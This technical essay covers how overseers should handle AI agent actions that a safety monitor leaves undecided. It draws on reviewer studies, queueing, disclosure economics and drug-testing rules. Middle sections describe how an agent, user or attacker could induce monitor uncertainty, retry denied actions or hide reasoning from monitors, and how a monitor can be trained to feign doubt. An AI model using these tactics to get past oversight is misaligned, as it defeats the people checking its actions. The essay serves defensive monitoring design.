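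According to Anthropic, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. They may well read plans more carefully, because plans arrive less often and describe the work in terms that users understand. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because a user can reject a safe plan just to get a different design. A low rejection rate also doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of actions if only 0.2% were harmful.

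Users' accounts and settings also provide evidence of fatigue. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

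None of these groups of people comes close to the 10.5% maximum miss rate for a reviewer in the running example. The monitor's 11% is also slightly too high, but an automated review costs cents instead of the example's $5, so a model can miss up to about 14% and still be cheaper than blocking. However, all these rates come from general test cases, and a monitor's undecided cases are probably harder. An overseer has to measure the second reviewer's miss rate on undecided cases, whether that reviewer is a person or a model.

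### When people and models make different mistakes

A person who is no more accurate than the monitor can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,957 questions, such as whether a robot's plan is unsafe or a model's message is deceptive. Groups of three people answered by vote and were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

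Errors also overlapped less between people and models than between two models. Among unsafe tasks that told a household robot exactly what to do, people refused 48 that Claude accepted, while Claude refused two that people accepted. But people did far worse than the models on questions about bias. This suggests choosing a person or a model as the second reviewer for each kind of case, based on their measured results on that kind.

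Using confidence to choose between the models' answers and the people's hardly worked. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone. Confidence was too weak a guide to who was right, with an AUC of about 0.7 for the models and 0.64 for agreement among the people.

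Showing people a model's suggestions made them less useful as a check. Where Claude was wrong, unassisted groups were right 37% of the time, compared with 21% for groups who saw three candidate answers from Claude. On detailed unsafe robot plans, accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. The researchers did not assign people to the conditions at random, and they chose questions that models found hard, so the exact figures may not carry over to monitoring. But a reviewer who follows the monitor's mistakes adds nothing. A simple precaution is to record the reviewer's own judgment before showing them the monitor's.

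These results are much more favourable to people than those of the tester study, in which people also missed almost everything the monitor missed. One likely reason is that Shi and colleagues paid people to think about each question, while for Anthropic's testers the dangerous command was an interruption. An overseer who relies on people should therefore give them few cases and enough time for each.

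### How many cases one reviewer can handle

The running example produces 440 undecided cases a day. Suppose each takes three minutes to review and one reviewer is always on duty, which in practice means employing four or five people. The reviews take 1,320 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the reviewer on duty is busy 92% of the time.

That seems to leave enough slack, but cases don't arrive at even intervals. In a simple queue, where cases arrive at random and review times vary around an average *s*, the mean time from arrival to decision is

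*s* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. Here that is 3 divided by 0.083, or 36 minutes, of which 33 are waiting.

| Cases per day | Reviewer busy | Mean time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 400 | 83% | 18 minutes |
| 440 | 92% | 36 minutes |
| 460 | 96% | 72 minutes |
| 480 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

Twenty more cases a day double the delay, and about 9% more make the backlog grow for as long as they keep coming. A slightly more cautious monitor or a few new teams using the agent could have this effect.

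At the earlier cost of $2 per hour of delay, a 36-minute wait adds about $1.20 to a review. Escalating stays cheaper than blocking until the average wait reaches nearly four hours. With 20% more cases than the example's 440, the backlog would grow by 48 cases a day, and the wait would pass that point on the second day.

Adding a second reviewer would cut the mean time to about four minutes. Sending fewer cases also helps. The overseer in the example already had reason to block the 40 undecided actions on live systems because of their 7.5% risk. Blocking them leaves 400 cases for a single reviewer and halves the mean time to 18 minutes.

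The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's accuracy doesn't decline. Each eight-hour shift would include about 147 cases, two of them harmful, and the catch rate of Anthropic's testers had fallen to 5% after 50 prompts. Working faster would shorten the queue but probably reduce accuracy further. Splitting the work among more people, with other tasks in between, costs more per case but may be the only way to keep the miss rate low enough for review to be worthwhile.

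### When every case arrives at once

The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently. This assumption fails when a single event makes many of them undecided. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the decision first.

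Waymo reported a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the power cut had caused a spike in confirmation requests. A backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and would now give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

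Each request may have been sensible on its own, and on a normal day the remote staff could presumably handle them. An overseer of agents would face the same problem if, for example, a renamed server made every action on it look unfamiliar. If all 417 actions from one hour of the example went to the reviewer at once, they would take 21 hours to review. The reviewer has time for only 40 extra cases a day, so the backlog would take about ten days to clear.

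Adding staff to handle a rare spike is expensive. Many of the cases in such a spike lack the same fact, so one answer can settle them together, as a notice about the power cut could have settled many of the cars' requests. The review software can group cases with the same cause and let the reviewer decide on the whole group. The overseer should also set an alarm on the queue's length and decide beforehand which cases to drop from it. For most agent actions the safe choice is to keep them blocked, but waiting can also do harm, as with a car stopped at a junction.

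### What to put in front of the reviewer

A reviewer can judge only what the prompt shows. In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. The researchers gave each of four groups a different version of such prompts.

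| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command details as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The last version quoted the user's restriction word for word, showed the exact action, and stated in one sentence what sending the file would do, with links to the supporting steps. Its advantage over the full log is uncertain because, with 20 people per group, the data are also compatible with no difference. It did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where each group approved 7 of 30.

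A reviewer may learn little about a command's effects from reading it. A build command such as "make clean" can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that isn't in the prompt. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command first in an isolated copy of the workspace, with the network off, and gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed. The system keeps the changes if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the earlier state.

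The test used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed files, each paired with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. When the reviewing model saw only the conversation, harm occurred in 18% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 62% of the harmless twins. With the report of observed effects, harm occurred in 8% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 1% of the twins. When the model had to predict the effects instead, harm occurred in 4% of the dangerous tasks, but the model still blocked 62% of the twins.

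The reviewer gained much more from a new observation than from thinking longer about the same text. Trial runs have limits, since a malicious tool could detect one and behave well, and a trial run cannot show what a remote service would do with a real request.

The escalation should state what the monitor could not determine, preferably as a question the reviewer can answer. "Should I delete the branches on the server too, or only your local copies?" is easier to answer well than a request to approve a deletion command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. The escalation should also give the deadline and say what will happen if nobody replies.

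If the command, the file or the recipient changes after the review, the system should request another review. Hossain and colleagues build this check into their design.

### If nobody answers

There may be no reviewer available at night or when a user has left an agent running and gone home. Claude Code hands control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and in an unattended run it ends the process instead. An overseer can handle a single unanswered question similarly, by keeping the action blocked while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on it.

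A reviewer's failure to answer in time must not count as approval for an action that would be hard to undo. In the example's queue, with one reviewer and 440 cases a day, about 19% of cases would take more than an hour, so roughly 83 actions a day would miss a one-hour deadline. Running those actions anyway would cost about $11,300 a day on average, compared with about $1,600 for leaving them blocked. Urgent repairs are again the exception, so they need a second person on call.

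Users can also set standing rules that answer some questions in advance, but many prefer not to. In a third group of Yan's study, 35 people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of those actions. A "never" rule for the few actions that a user would always refuse works even when nobody is there to answer, and it leaves fewer cases in the queue.

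## When the monitored party gains from uncertainty

The undecided cases so far have arisen by accident, from a vague instruction, an unfamiliar tool or an outage. But if an overseer treats undecided actions more leniently than flagged ones, anyone who expects a flag is better off when the monitor cannot decide. Induced uncertainty is indecision that someone causes on purpose to get this leniency. Its source could be the agent, its user, or an attacker whose instructions the agent has picked up from a web page.

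How much the monitored party gains from uncertainty depends on what the overseer does with undecided actions. In the running example, a flagged action never runs. An undecided harmful action always runs if the overseer's rule is to proceed, and never runs if the rule is to block. If the rule is to escalate, the action runs 5% of the time with the better reviewer and 86% of the time with a reviewer who does no better than Anthropic's paid testers.

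A party that cannot predict the monitor's verdict takes a risk by causing doubt. In the example, if the party does not interfere, a harmful action has a 10% chance of being cleared and a 30% chance of going undecided, so with the better reviewer it runs 11.5% of the time. Ensuring that the monitor is undecided would lower that to 5%, so causing doubt would backfire. With the worse reviewer, it would raise the chance from 36% to 86%. The two strategies are equally likely to succeed when the reviewer's miss rate *m* equals 0.1 + 0.3*m*, which is about 14%. Below that rate, only a party that knows its action would be flagged gains from causing doubt.

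Now suppose that all 20 harmful actions became undecided. There would be 454 undecided actions a day, and their risk would rise from 1.4% to 4.4%. That is above the 2.8% threshold at which blocking becomes cheaper than escalating, so blocking would cost about $8,700 a day, compared with $12,400 for escalating. Most of the people affected by the blocking would have done nothing wrong, because 434 of the blocked actions would be harmless.

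An overseer who chooses a response based on the latest risk estimate can keep switching back and forth. Once the overseer blocks actions the monitor cannot decide on, nobody gains from causing doubt. The risk may then fall back to 1.4%, which makes escalating look like the best option again. But if the overseer returns to escalating, people can again gain from causing doubt. It is safer to choose a response based on the risk expected once people know what the response is.

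If a developer rewards an agent in training for completed tasks, and actions the monitor cannot decide on usually go ahead, the training will tend to reinforce any habit that leaves the monitor unsure, even if the agent never plans to cause doubt. It is harder to establish whether agents also create doubt deliberately. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report on the institute's tests, several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening.

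In one of the tests, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, points out that the models had explicit instructions and that the institute gave no figures for real use. The test is evidence that models can withhold information from a monitor when told to, but it doesn't show how often an agent would create uncertainty for its own benefit.

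### The economics of silence

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows the quality of a product and can either prove it or say nothing. Grossman and Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that buyers who are sceptical of silence force sellers to disclose what they know.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and buyers pay the quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so any seller with a quality above 50 would do better by proving it. Buyers would then know that a silent seller's quality was below 50 and would offer 25, so every seller above 25 would prove their quality too. The offer keeps halving until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling. Similarly, an overseer that assumes the worst about undecided actions gives anyone with a harmless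 action a reason to show that it is harmless.

The argument assumes that the seller can prove any true claim, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains in its summary of this research. An honest agent often can't prove that its claims are true. For example, if the user wrote "clean up old branches", the agent may be unable to prove which branches the user meant.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers withhold information that would move the share price. In Dye's model, some managers have no information and cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one who knows nothing.

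The seller example can show how much this matters. Let *q* be the share of sellers who know nothing about their product, and measure quality from 0 to 1. Informed sellers stay silent if their quality is below the price *t* that buyers offer for a silent seller's product. Buyers offer the average quality of the silent group, so

*t* = (*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*)

which simplifies to

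*t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

If a quarter of sellers know nothing, *t* is 0.33, and the worst third of informed sellers can hide among them. If only 1% know nothing, *t* is 0.09, and the worst 9% can still hide. Sellers who know nothing have become 25 times rarer, but the share of informed sellers who can hide among them has fallen less than fourfold. An overseer who improves the monitor or asks users for clearer instructions will therefore make hiding harder, but even a small number of innocent undecided cases still makes it possible.

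*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that some withholding can also persist when readers can choose among only a few actions. In the seller example, buyers lower their offer a little for every bit of bad news they infer. An overseer, by contrast, can do little more than proceed, escalate or block. In the running example, the monitor could become undecided on another six harmful actions before the risk passed 2.8% and the response with the lowest expected loss changed.

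*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists two further obstacles, the cost of disclosing and readers who are naive about silence. An overseer who assumes that undecided actions are no riskier than average is naive in this sense. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) find that disclosure becomes more common in their model as disclosure costs fall. Scepticism therefore works best when an honest party can easily clear up the doubt.

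### Drug tests without a clear result

The US Department of Transportation requires drug tests for employees in safety-sensitive transport jobs, and has had to decide how sceptically to treat unclear results. Some employees would rather have an unclear result than a positive one, but others have unclear results because of an illness, a medicine or a laboratory error. eCFR's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs*, the text of 49 CFR Part 40 as of July 2026, sets out a response to each kind of result.

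A physician called the medical review officer interprets the laboratory's findings. Several rules for urine depend on creatinine, a waste product normally present in it. The figures below are in milligrams per decilitre.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Positive but dilute | Counts as positive |
| Negative but dilute, creatinine above 5 | The employer may order another test, under a policy that treats all employees alike |
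| Negative but dilute, creatinine from 2 to 5 | Immediate second test under direct observation |
| Invalid: the laboratory cannot reach any other finding | The officer cancels the test; without an acceptable medical explanation, an observed test follows at once |
| Substituted: not consistent with normal human urine | Counts as a refusal unless the employee proves a medical explanation |
| Too little urine after three hours | Cancelled if there is an adequate medical explanation, otherwise a refusal |
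| Refused, for example by leaving early or declining a required retest | The penalties of the transport agency concerned |
| Rejected because of a handling error, such as mismatched numbers | Cancelled, usually with no further test |

Drug testers treat a dilute sample differently depending on the result. Dilution can hide a drug but cannot add one, so it casts doubt only on a negative result. An overseer can apply the same reasoning to a monitor's evidence. A gap in the record weakens a finding that the action is harmless much more than it weakens clear signs of harm in the remaining record.

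A cancelled test is neither positive nor negative, and its effect depends on why the employee took it. If a random test is cancelled, an employee with an acceptable medical explanation keeps working. Someone who needs a negative result to start or return to a job cannot do so with a cancelled test. Similarly, an overseer could let a reversible edit run after an unclear verdict but require explicit clearance for a payment.

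The retest is also harder to spoil than the original. Someone watches the employee provide the sample, and the employee gets as little notice as possible. After an unexplained invalid result, the officer recommends a different kind of sample if practicable, such as oral fluid, which always counts as directly observed. An unclear result therefore leads to a stricter test rather than leniency or an automatic penalty.

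If a second test is invalid for the same reason as the first, the retesting stops, though an employee who needs a negative result must have a medical evaluation. If the reason is different, another observed test follows immediately and without warning. This makes sense because a lasting medical condition would probably cause the same problem each time, while a new problem is harder to explain innocently. An overseer who records why each action went undecided could apply the same rule to repeated attempts at one action.

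The burden of proof grows as an innocent explanation becomes less likely. An employee doesn't have to explain a dilute sample, but if the sample counts as substituted, they must show the medical review officer in an interview that their body could have produced it. The officer may allow up to five more days if the employee seems likely to produce relevant evidence. The employee can also ask for a second laboratory to test the other half of the sample.

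The threshold for treating a sample as impossible rather than suspicious has changed. According to DOT, the transport department, an earlier version of the rules classed a sample as substituted if its creatinine was 5 or less and its density was also abnormal. The employee then usually faced consequences equivalent to those of a positive test, and the criteria were controversial. Creatinine must now be below 2, so a sample between 2 and 5 that once could have counted as a refusal now leads to an observed retest.

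Observation can intrude on privacy. Federal Register's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2023) describes urine collection as a potentially invasive search, so the Department of Transportation allows direct observation only for cause, such as suspicious activity or an irregular laboratory finding. Investigating an agent's action can also be intrusive if it requires reading a user's private files or a whole day's messages. An overseer could likewise save the most intrusive checks for cases with a specific reason for suspicion.

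### When undecided means blocked

Stopping every action the monitor cannot decide on creates a different incentive. Anyone who wants to disrupt the work gains by keeping the monitor from deciding on harmless actions. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Lorenz and others on such attacks, in which outsiders trigger a system's fallback so often that the system becomes less available or needs costly human help.

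Escalation does not remove this danger. The single reviewer in the example has time for only 40 more cases a day, so if an attacker could leave the monitor undecided about 50 harmless actions a day, the backlog would keep growing. The overseer therefore has to consider who would gain from each outcome. Hardly anyone benefits from delaying the deletion of old test files, but someone who has stolen a password benefits from delaying the action that would revoke it. This is another reason to have a second person on call for urgent repairs.

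The monitor's owner may also gain from uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly refusing them. The lender's model labels these applicants "uncertain" and sends them into a long review, where many give up, so regulators see few outright refusals. A company that sells both agents and a monitor could do something similar to a rival's agents, whose users would see only delays and requests for more information.

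Rabanser and colleagues trained models to be less confident about a chosen group while still giving the right answers. An audit that measures only accuracy would miss this. In a test on loan repayment, the group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after.

### Detecting artificial doubt

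Such a model is right much more often than its stated confidence implies. Confidential Guardian, a detection method from Rabanser and colleagues, measures this gap. An auditor runs the model on reference cases with known answers, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. If the stated confidence is about 60% on 100 cases and 95 of the predictions are correct, the gap is about 35 percentage points.

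The expected calibration error combines the bins into one figure:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

An average can hide a large gap in a small bin, so the method requires the gap in every bin to stay within a limit the auditor sets. The table gives the results on four real datasets. The last column shows the gap in the bin where the artificial doubt should appear.

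| Task | Group that the model was made to doubt | Share of cases | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in that bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Young applicants with low scores, home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 11 points |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 9 points |
| Object recognition | Pictures of willows | 1.0% | 6.6% | 18.2% | 58 points |
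| Age from photographs | White men | 22.9% | 6.7% | 17.3% | 33 points |

The averages probably make detection look easier than it would be. Willows made up 1% of the pictures, so a change in confidence on willows alone could have moved the ECE by at most two points, but the ECE rose by almost 12. Either the extra training also changed the model's confidence on other pictures, or the cases used to calculate the ECE included a larger share of willows. An owner who changed only the targeted cases would hardly affect the average, so the auditor would have to rely on checking individual bins.

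The auditor also needs to know that the owner is testing the model customers use and reporting its real confidence, but the owner may not want to reveal the model. Confidential Guardian handles this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The owner commits to one model and proves that its calibration is within the limit on the reference cases. Proving only that the model produced the scores would not be enough, because the owner could have built artificial doubt into the model.

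These proofs are practical for small models. They took 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. The model that judged ages would need an estimated 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000 cases. Language models are usually far larger than either. An overseer who runs the monitor can skip the cryptography and compare confidence with accuracy directly.

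The reference cases must include the group that the owner is targeting. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of that group from the reference data, detection became steadily less reliable. Only a few such cases may be needed. If a model outputs 60% confidence on each of 20 cases and its true accuracy is 60%, the chance that it gets at least 19 right is about 1 in 2,000. But if the group makes up 2% of all cases, an auditor would need a random sample of about 1,000 to get 20 from that group, and may not know which group to look for.

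Models can become badly calibrated by accident, so a large calibration gap doesn't prove bad intent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend treating a failed check as a reason to investigate. A cautious cheat can also make detection harder by reducing the model's confidence only slightly, but this makes the targeted group harder to separate from everyone else.

For an agent's overseer, the calibration check's most important limit is that it tests only the monitor, not the party being monitored. If an agent or its user has made the record truly ambiguous, the monitor's low confidence is justified and its calibration will look fine. The check also doesn't work for a monitor that gives only an "unsure" label, because there is no confidence score to compare. For that kind of monitor, the earlier test of running it with and without the label serves a similar purpose, since "unsure" verdicts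 on cases it gets right without the label would be suspicious.

### Abstaining on hostile inputs

A monitor that can decline to answer is, in principle, not much easier to defend against attack than one that must always choose a label, even though it only has to notice that something is wrong with an input. Florian Tramèr proved this in 2022 for attackers who can alter an input by up to a certain distance. He showed that a classifier that reliably either rejects such inputs or labels them correctly can be used to build one that labels every input correctly against attackers limited to half that distance.

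To label an input, the construction searches within half the distance for any point that the original classifier accepts, and uses the label it gives that point. The unaltered input is within that range, so the search will find something provided the original classifier accepts the unaltered input. Any point it finds lies within the full distance of the unaltered input, where the original classifier correctly labels everything it accepts. The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof means that a claim of near-perfect detection of hostile inputs is, in effect, also a claim of a major advance in robust classification. When Tramèr applied this test to 13 published detectors, the claims for 11 of them implied robustness far beyond the best known at the time.

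Surbhi Goel and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in 2023 for a different problem. Their learner sees a long sequence of inputs, most drawn at random from one source, while an adversary inserts others at will. The learner may abstain, and it learns the right answer after each round. It is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on ordinary inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can keep its errors low even though it never learns which inputs the adversary inserted.

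The theory assumes that abstaining on hostile inputs does no harm. That is reasonable for a support tool that can hand an odd case back to a doctor, but not for a monitor whose undecided cases proceed, since an adversary then benefits from abstention, or for one whose undecided cases stop urgent work. The overseer has to keep the harm low through how undecided cases are handled, which the theory takes as given.

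### Taking away the gain

Asking an agent for a clearer version of its action is often the easiest way to keep it from gaining from the monitor's uncertainty. Claude Code, for example, blocks an unclear delete command until the agent writes out the exact path. A harmless agent can usually supply the path easily, and the monitor can then judge a specific action.

Suppose in the running example that a resubmission costs $1 and gets 80% of the 434 harmless undecided actions through. The daily cost of blocking undecided actions then falls from $8,680 to about $2,200. The saving disappears if resubmission also lets through 0.65 harmful actions a day. That is 11% of the usual six harmful undecided actions, but only 3% of the 20 that arise if people cause doubt on purpose. Since the example's monitor clears 10% of harmful actions on first review, resubmission is safe against deliberate doubt only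 if it adds facts that make the second review more accurate.

Those facts should come from a source the agent does not control. According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved changes before a command that would discard them, and shows the monitor the result. A user's approval also has to be specific. Telling Claude "you can force-push" does not authorize a forced overwrite, because the user has not named the branch. In Codex, a user can override a denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks it.

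Without a limit on resubmissions, the monitored party could keep trying to get a harmful action cleared. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being cleared, the chance that at least one would be cleared is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. The real figures are probably lower, since a monitor that stops an action once will tend to stop it again, but they still rise with each attempt.

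Claude Code and Codex both count denials. Claude Code's limits are three in a row or 20 in total, and users cannot change them. Codex's limits are three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, counted within a single turn of the agent's work. The count of denials in a row resets whenever the agent does something acceptable, so each system needs its second limit to catch an agent that mixes denied actions with ordinary work.

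What the system does at the limit matters as much as where the limit is set. Codex ends the turn with a warning. Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which helps if the monitor has misunderstood the task. But if the user approves nearly every prompt, reaching the limit makes a harmful action more likely to run. An overseer should hand control only to a reviewer who is at least as strict as the monitor. Anthropic's original design ended unattended runs at the limit because there was no user to ask, but by November 2026 the system blocked only the action and let the agent keep working.

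These counters cover denials, so an overseer whose monitor can return an undecided result needs to count those results separately. The example's monitor is undecided on 4.35% of harmless actions. If the cases are independent, a limit of three undecided actions in total would stop about four in five harmless tasks of 100 actions, while a limit of three in a row would stop fewer than 1%. One vague instruction can leave several actions undecided, so the true figure for three in a row would be higher. The overseer should therefore ask the user a question when the limit is reached, before ending the task. An undecided result also shouldn't reset the count of denials in a row.

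To find out whether anyone is causing doubt on purpose, the overseer has to investigate random undecided cases, as in the earlier estimate of their risk. It can't be detected from any of these measures or from the total number of undecided cases. If all 20 harmful actions became undecided, the daily total would rise only from 440 to 454, and it already varies by about 20 from day to day by chance. With 50 investigations a day for five days, the overseer would expect to find three or four harmful actions normally and 11 if all 20 had become undecided. An alarm set at eight would detect the change 87% of the time and go off by chance about 2% of the time.

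Investigation can also deter harmful actions if there are penalties for being caught. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds penalties to the economists' models of silence. In the example, 50 investigations a day give each of the 454 undecided actions an 11% chance of selection. If investigators always recognise a harmful action and the reviewer misses 5% of them, a penalty of about half the gain from getting one through is enough to remove the incentive to try. If the reviewer misses 86%, the penalty has to be almost eight times the gain. The threat of losing a contract may deter a developer, and the threat of losing access may deter a user. An agent in the middle of a task probably won't be deterred unless its training included similar penalties.

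Counting undecided cases separately for each agent can reveal an unusual rise for one agent that is hard to see in the total. Suppose 20 agents take 500 actions a day each. Each would normally have about 22 undecided cases, give or take five. If one agent took all 20 harmful actions and they all became undecided, its count would rise to about 41, far outside the normal range. If each agent took one, no agent's count would stand out. Counts should be compared between agents that do similar work, since an agent with a new kind of task may have a high count simply because the monitor has seen little like it.

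## Counting undecided cases when a monitor is tested

Overseers choose monitors largely by their error rates in tests. Those rates depend on how the tester counted undecided cases, and a change in the counting rule can affect them more than a real improvement in the monitor. The table gives the running example's results under five counting rules. A system that catches 60% of harmful actions has a miss rate of 40%.

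| How the tester counts undecided actions | Harmful actions caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 12 of 14 (86%) | 48 of 9,546 (0.50%) |
| As cleared | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 9,980 (0.48%) |
| As flagged | 18 of 20 (90%) | 482 of 9,980 (4.8%) |
| As errors | 12 of 20 (60%) | 482 of 9,980 (4.8%) |
| As correct | 18 of 20 (90%) | 48 of 9,980 (0.48%) |

Counting undecided actions as cleared describes a system that lets them run, and counting them as flagged describes one that blocks them. Counting them all as errors or all as correct gives the limits for a system that escalates them to a reviewer. Those limits are 60% and 4.8% if the reviewer gets every undecided case wrong, and 90% and 0.48% if the reviewer gets every one right. Dropping undecided actions from the count doesn't describe any real system, because every action either runs or doesn't.

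The rule can also change which of two monitors looks better. Suppose a second monitor always gives a verdict, catches 16 of the 20 harmful actions (80%) and stops 100 harmless ones (1%). If the tester drops undecided cases, the monitor in the example looks better on both measures. But at the costs used earlier, the second monitor's errors cost about $42,000 a day, while the monitor in the example costs about $81,000 if undecided actions run and $30,000 if the system blocks them. A buyer can't choose between the two without knowing what will happen to undecided actions.

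Dropping undecided cases also improves a monitor's score when it leaves hard cases undecided. If the monitor in the example became undecided on one of the two harmful actions it now clears, its reported catch rate would rise from 86% to 92%, but a system that lets undecided actions run would be no safer. Selective risk has the same weakness, so it is hard to interpret without the coverage.

### How medical studies report unclear results

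STARD, a checklist for studies of medical tests, includes an item on unclear results. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* says researchers should report how often such results occurred and why, and notes that some studies have found them in up to 40% of cases. But Shinkins and colleagues looked at 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% of the studies had reported unclear results adequately.

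The usual remedy is a table with a separate row for unclear results, as in the running example. Shinkins and colleagues would use that row only for tests that worked but gave unclear results, and would list failed tests separately with their causes. For a monitor, the row would contain only unsure verdicts, while timeouts and unreadable replies would go in the separate list.

Shinkins and colleagues use a scan for bladder cancer to show how counting rules affect a test's measured accuracy. Of 148 patients with cancer, 130 had a positive scan, 8 a negative one and 10 an inconclusive one. Of 599 patients without cancer, 1 had a positive scan, 497 a negative one and 101 an inconclusive one. If the inconclusive scans are left out, the test looks almost perfect. It catches 94% of cancers, and 99% of patients with a positive scan have the disease.

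Doctors would have to examine patients with inconclusive scans by passing a rigid instrument into the bladder, as they would after a positive scan. Shinkins and colleagues therefore count inconclusive scans as positive. Counted this way, the scan catches 95% of cancers, but its false-alarm rate is 17% and only 58% of the patients sent for the examination have cancer. In general, Shinkins and colleagues advise analysing a test the way doctors will use it.

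The same advice applies to the monitor in the example. One in five of the actions it flags is harmful, so if the system blocks only flagged actions, 80% of blocks are needless. If it also blocks undecided actions, it stops 500 actions a day, of which 18 are harmful, and 96% of blocks are needless. Users would not learn of this increase from a test report that dropped the undecided cases.

### Counting unclear results against the test

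A stricter approach, called "intention to diagnose", counts every unclear result as a mistake, either a false negative if the patient has the disease or a false positive if not. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend it as a way to avoid overstating accuracy.

The best-known application is to CT scans that look for narrowed arteries in the heart. Doctors can't always read these scans, especially where calcium has built up in the artery walls. Schütz's doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), summarises a 2012 paper by Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey that found 120 suitable studies. Only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, had enough detail to compare the counting rules. The test caught 98.2% of patients with narrowed arteries when unreadable scans were left out, and 92.7% when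 they were counted against it.

*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) analyses the same 26 studies with a slightly different statistical model and gives results for four rules.

| How unreadable scans count | Patients with disease caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 12.6% |
| As positive | 98.1% | 24.1% |
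| As negative | 91.7% | 11.0% |
| Against the test | 91.7% | 23.8% |

The row that counts unreadable scans as positive is probably closest to medical practice. In their systematic review of the clinical effectiveness of these scans, Paech and Weston (2011) point out that a patient with an unreadable scan will most likely go on to the invasive examination, just as a patient with a positive scan would. On that basis, unreadable scans cause hardly any extra missed disease, but they nearly double the share of healthy patients who have an unnecessary invasive examination. Intention to diagnose gives about the right rate of false alarms, but it makes missed disease look four times as common as it would be in practice.

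The choice of rule doesn't always matter this much. Paech and Weston pooled 18 studies that had kept their unclear results, then repeated the calculation with four more studies. The catch rate fell from 98.2% to 98.0% and the false-alarm rate from 18.4% to 16.8%.

Ma and colleagues object that intention to diagnose understates a test's accuracy. Suppose that, among patients with the disease, whether a scan is readable is unrelated to what it would have shown if readable. The readable scans are then a fair sample, and leaving out the rest gives the right catch rate. The same reasoning applies to healthy patients, and it holds even if unreadable scans are more common in one group than in the other. In simulations where 10% of results were missing in this way, leaving them out gave almost exactly the true figures, while intention to diagnose understated the catch rate by 12.6%.

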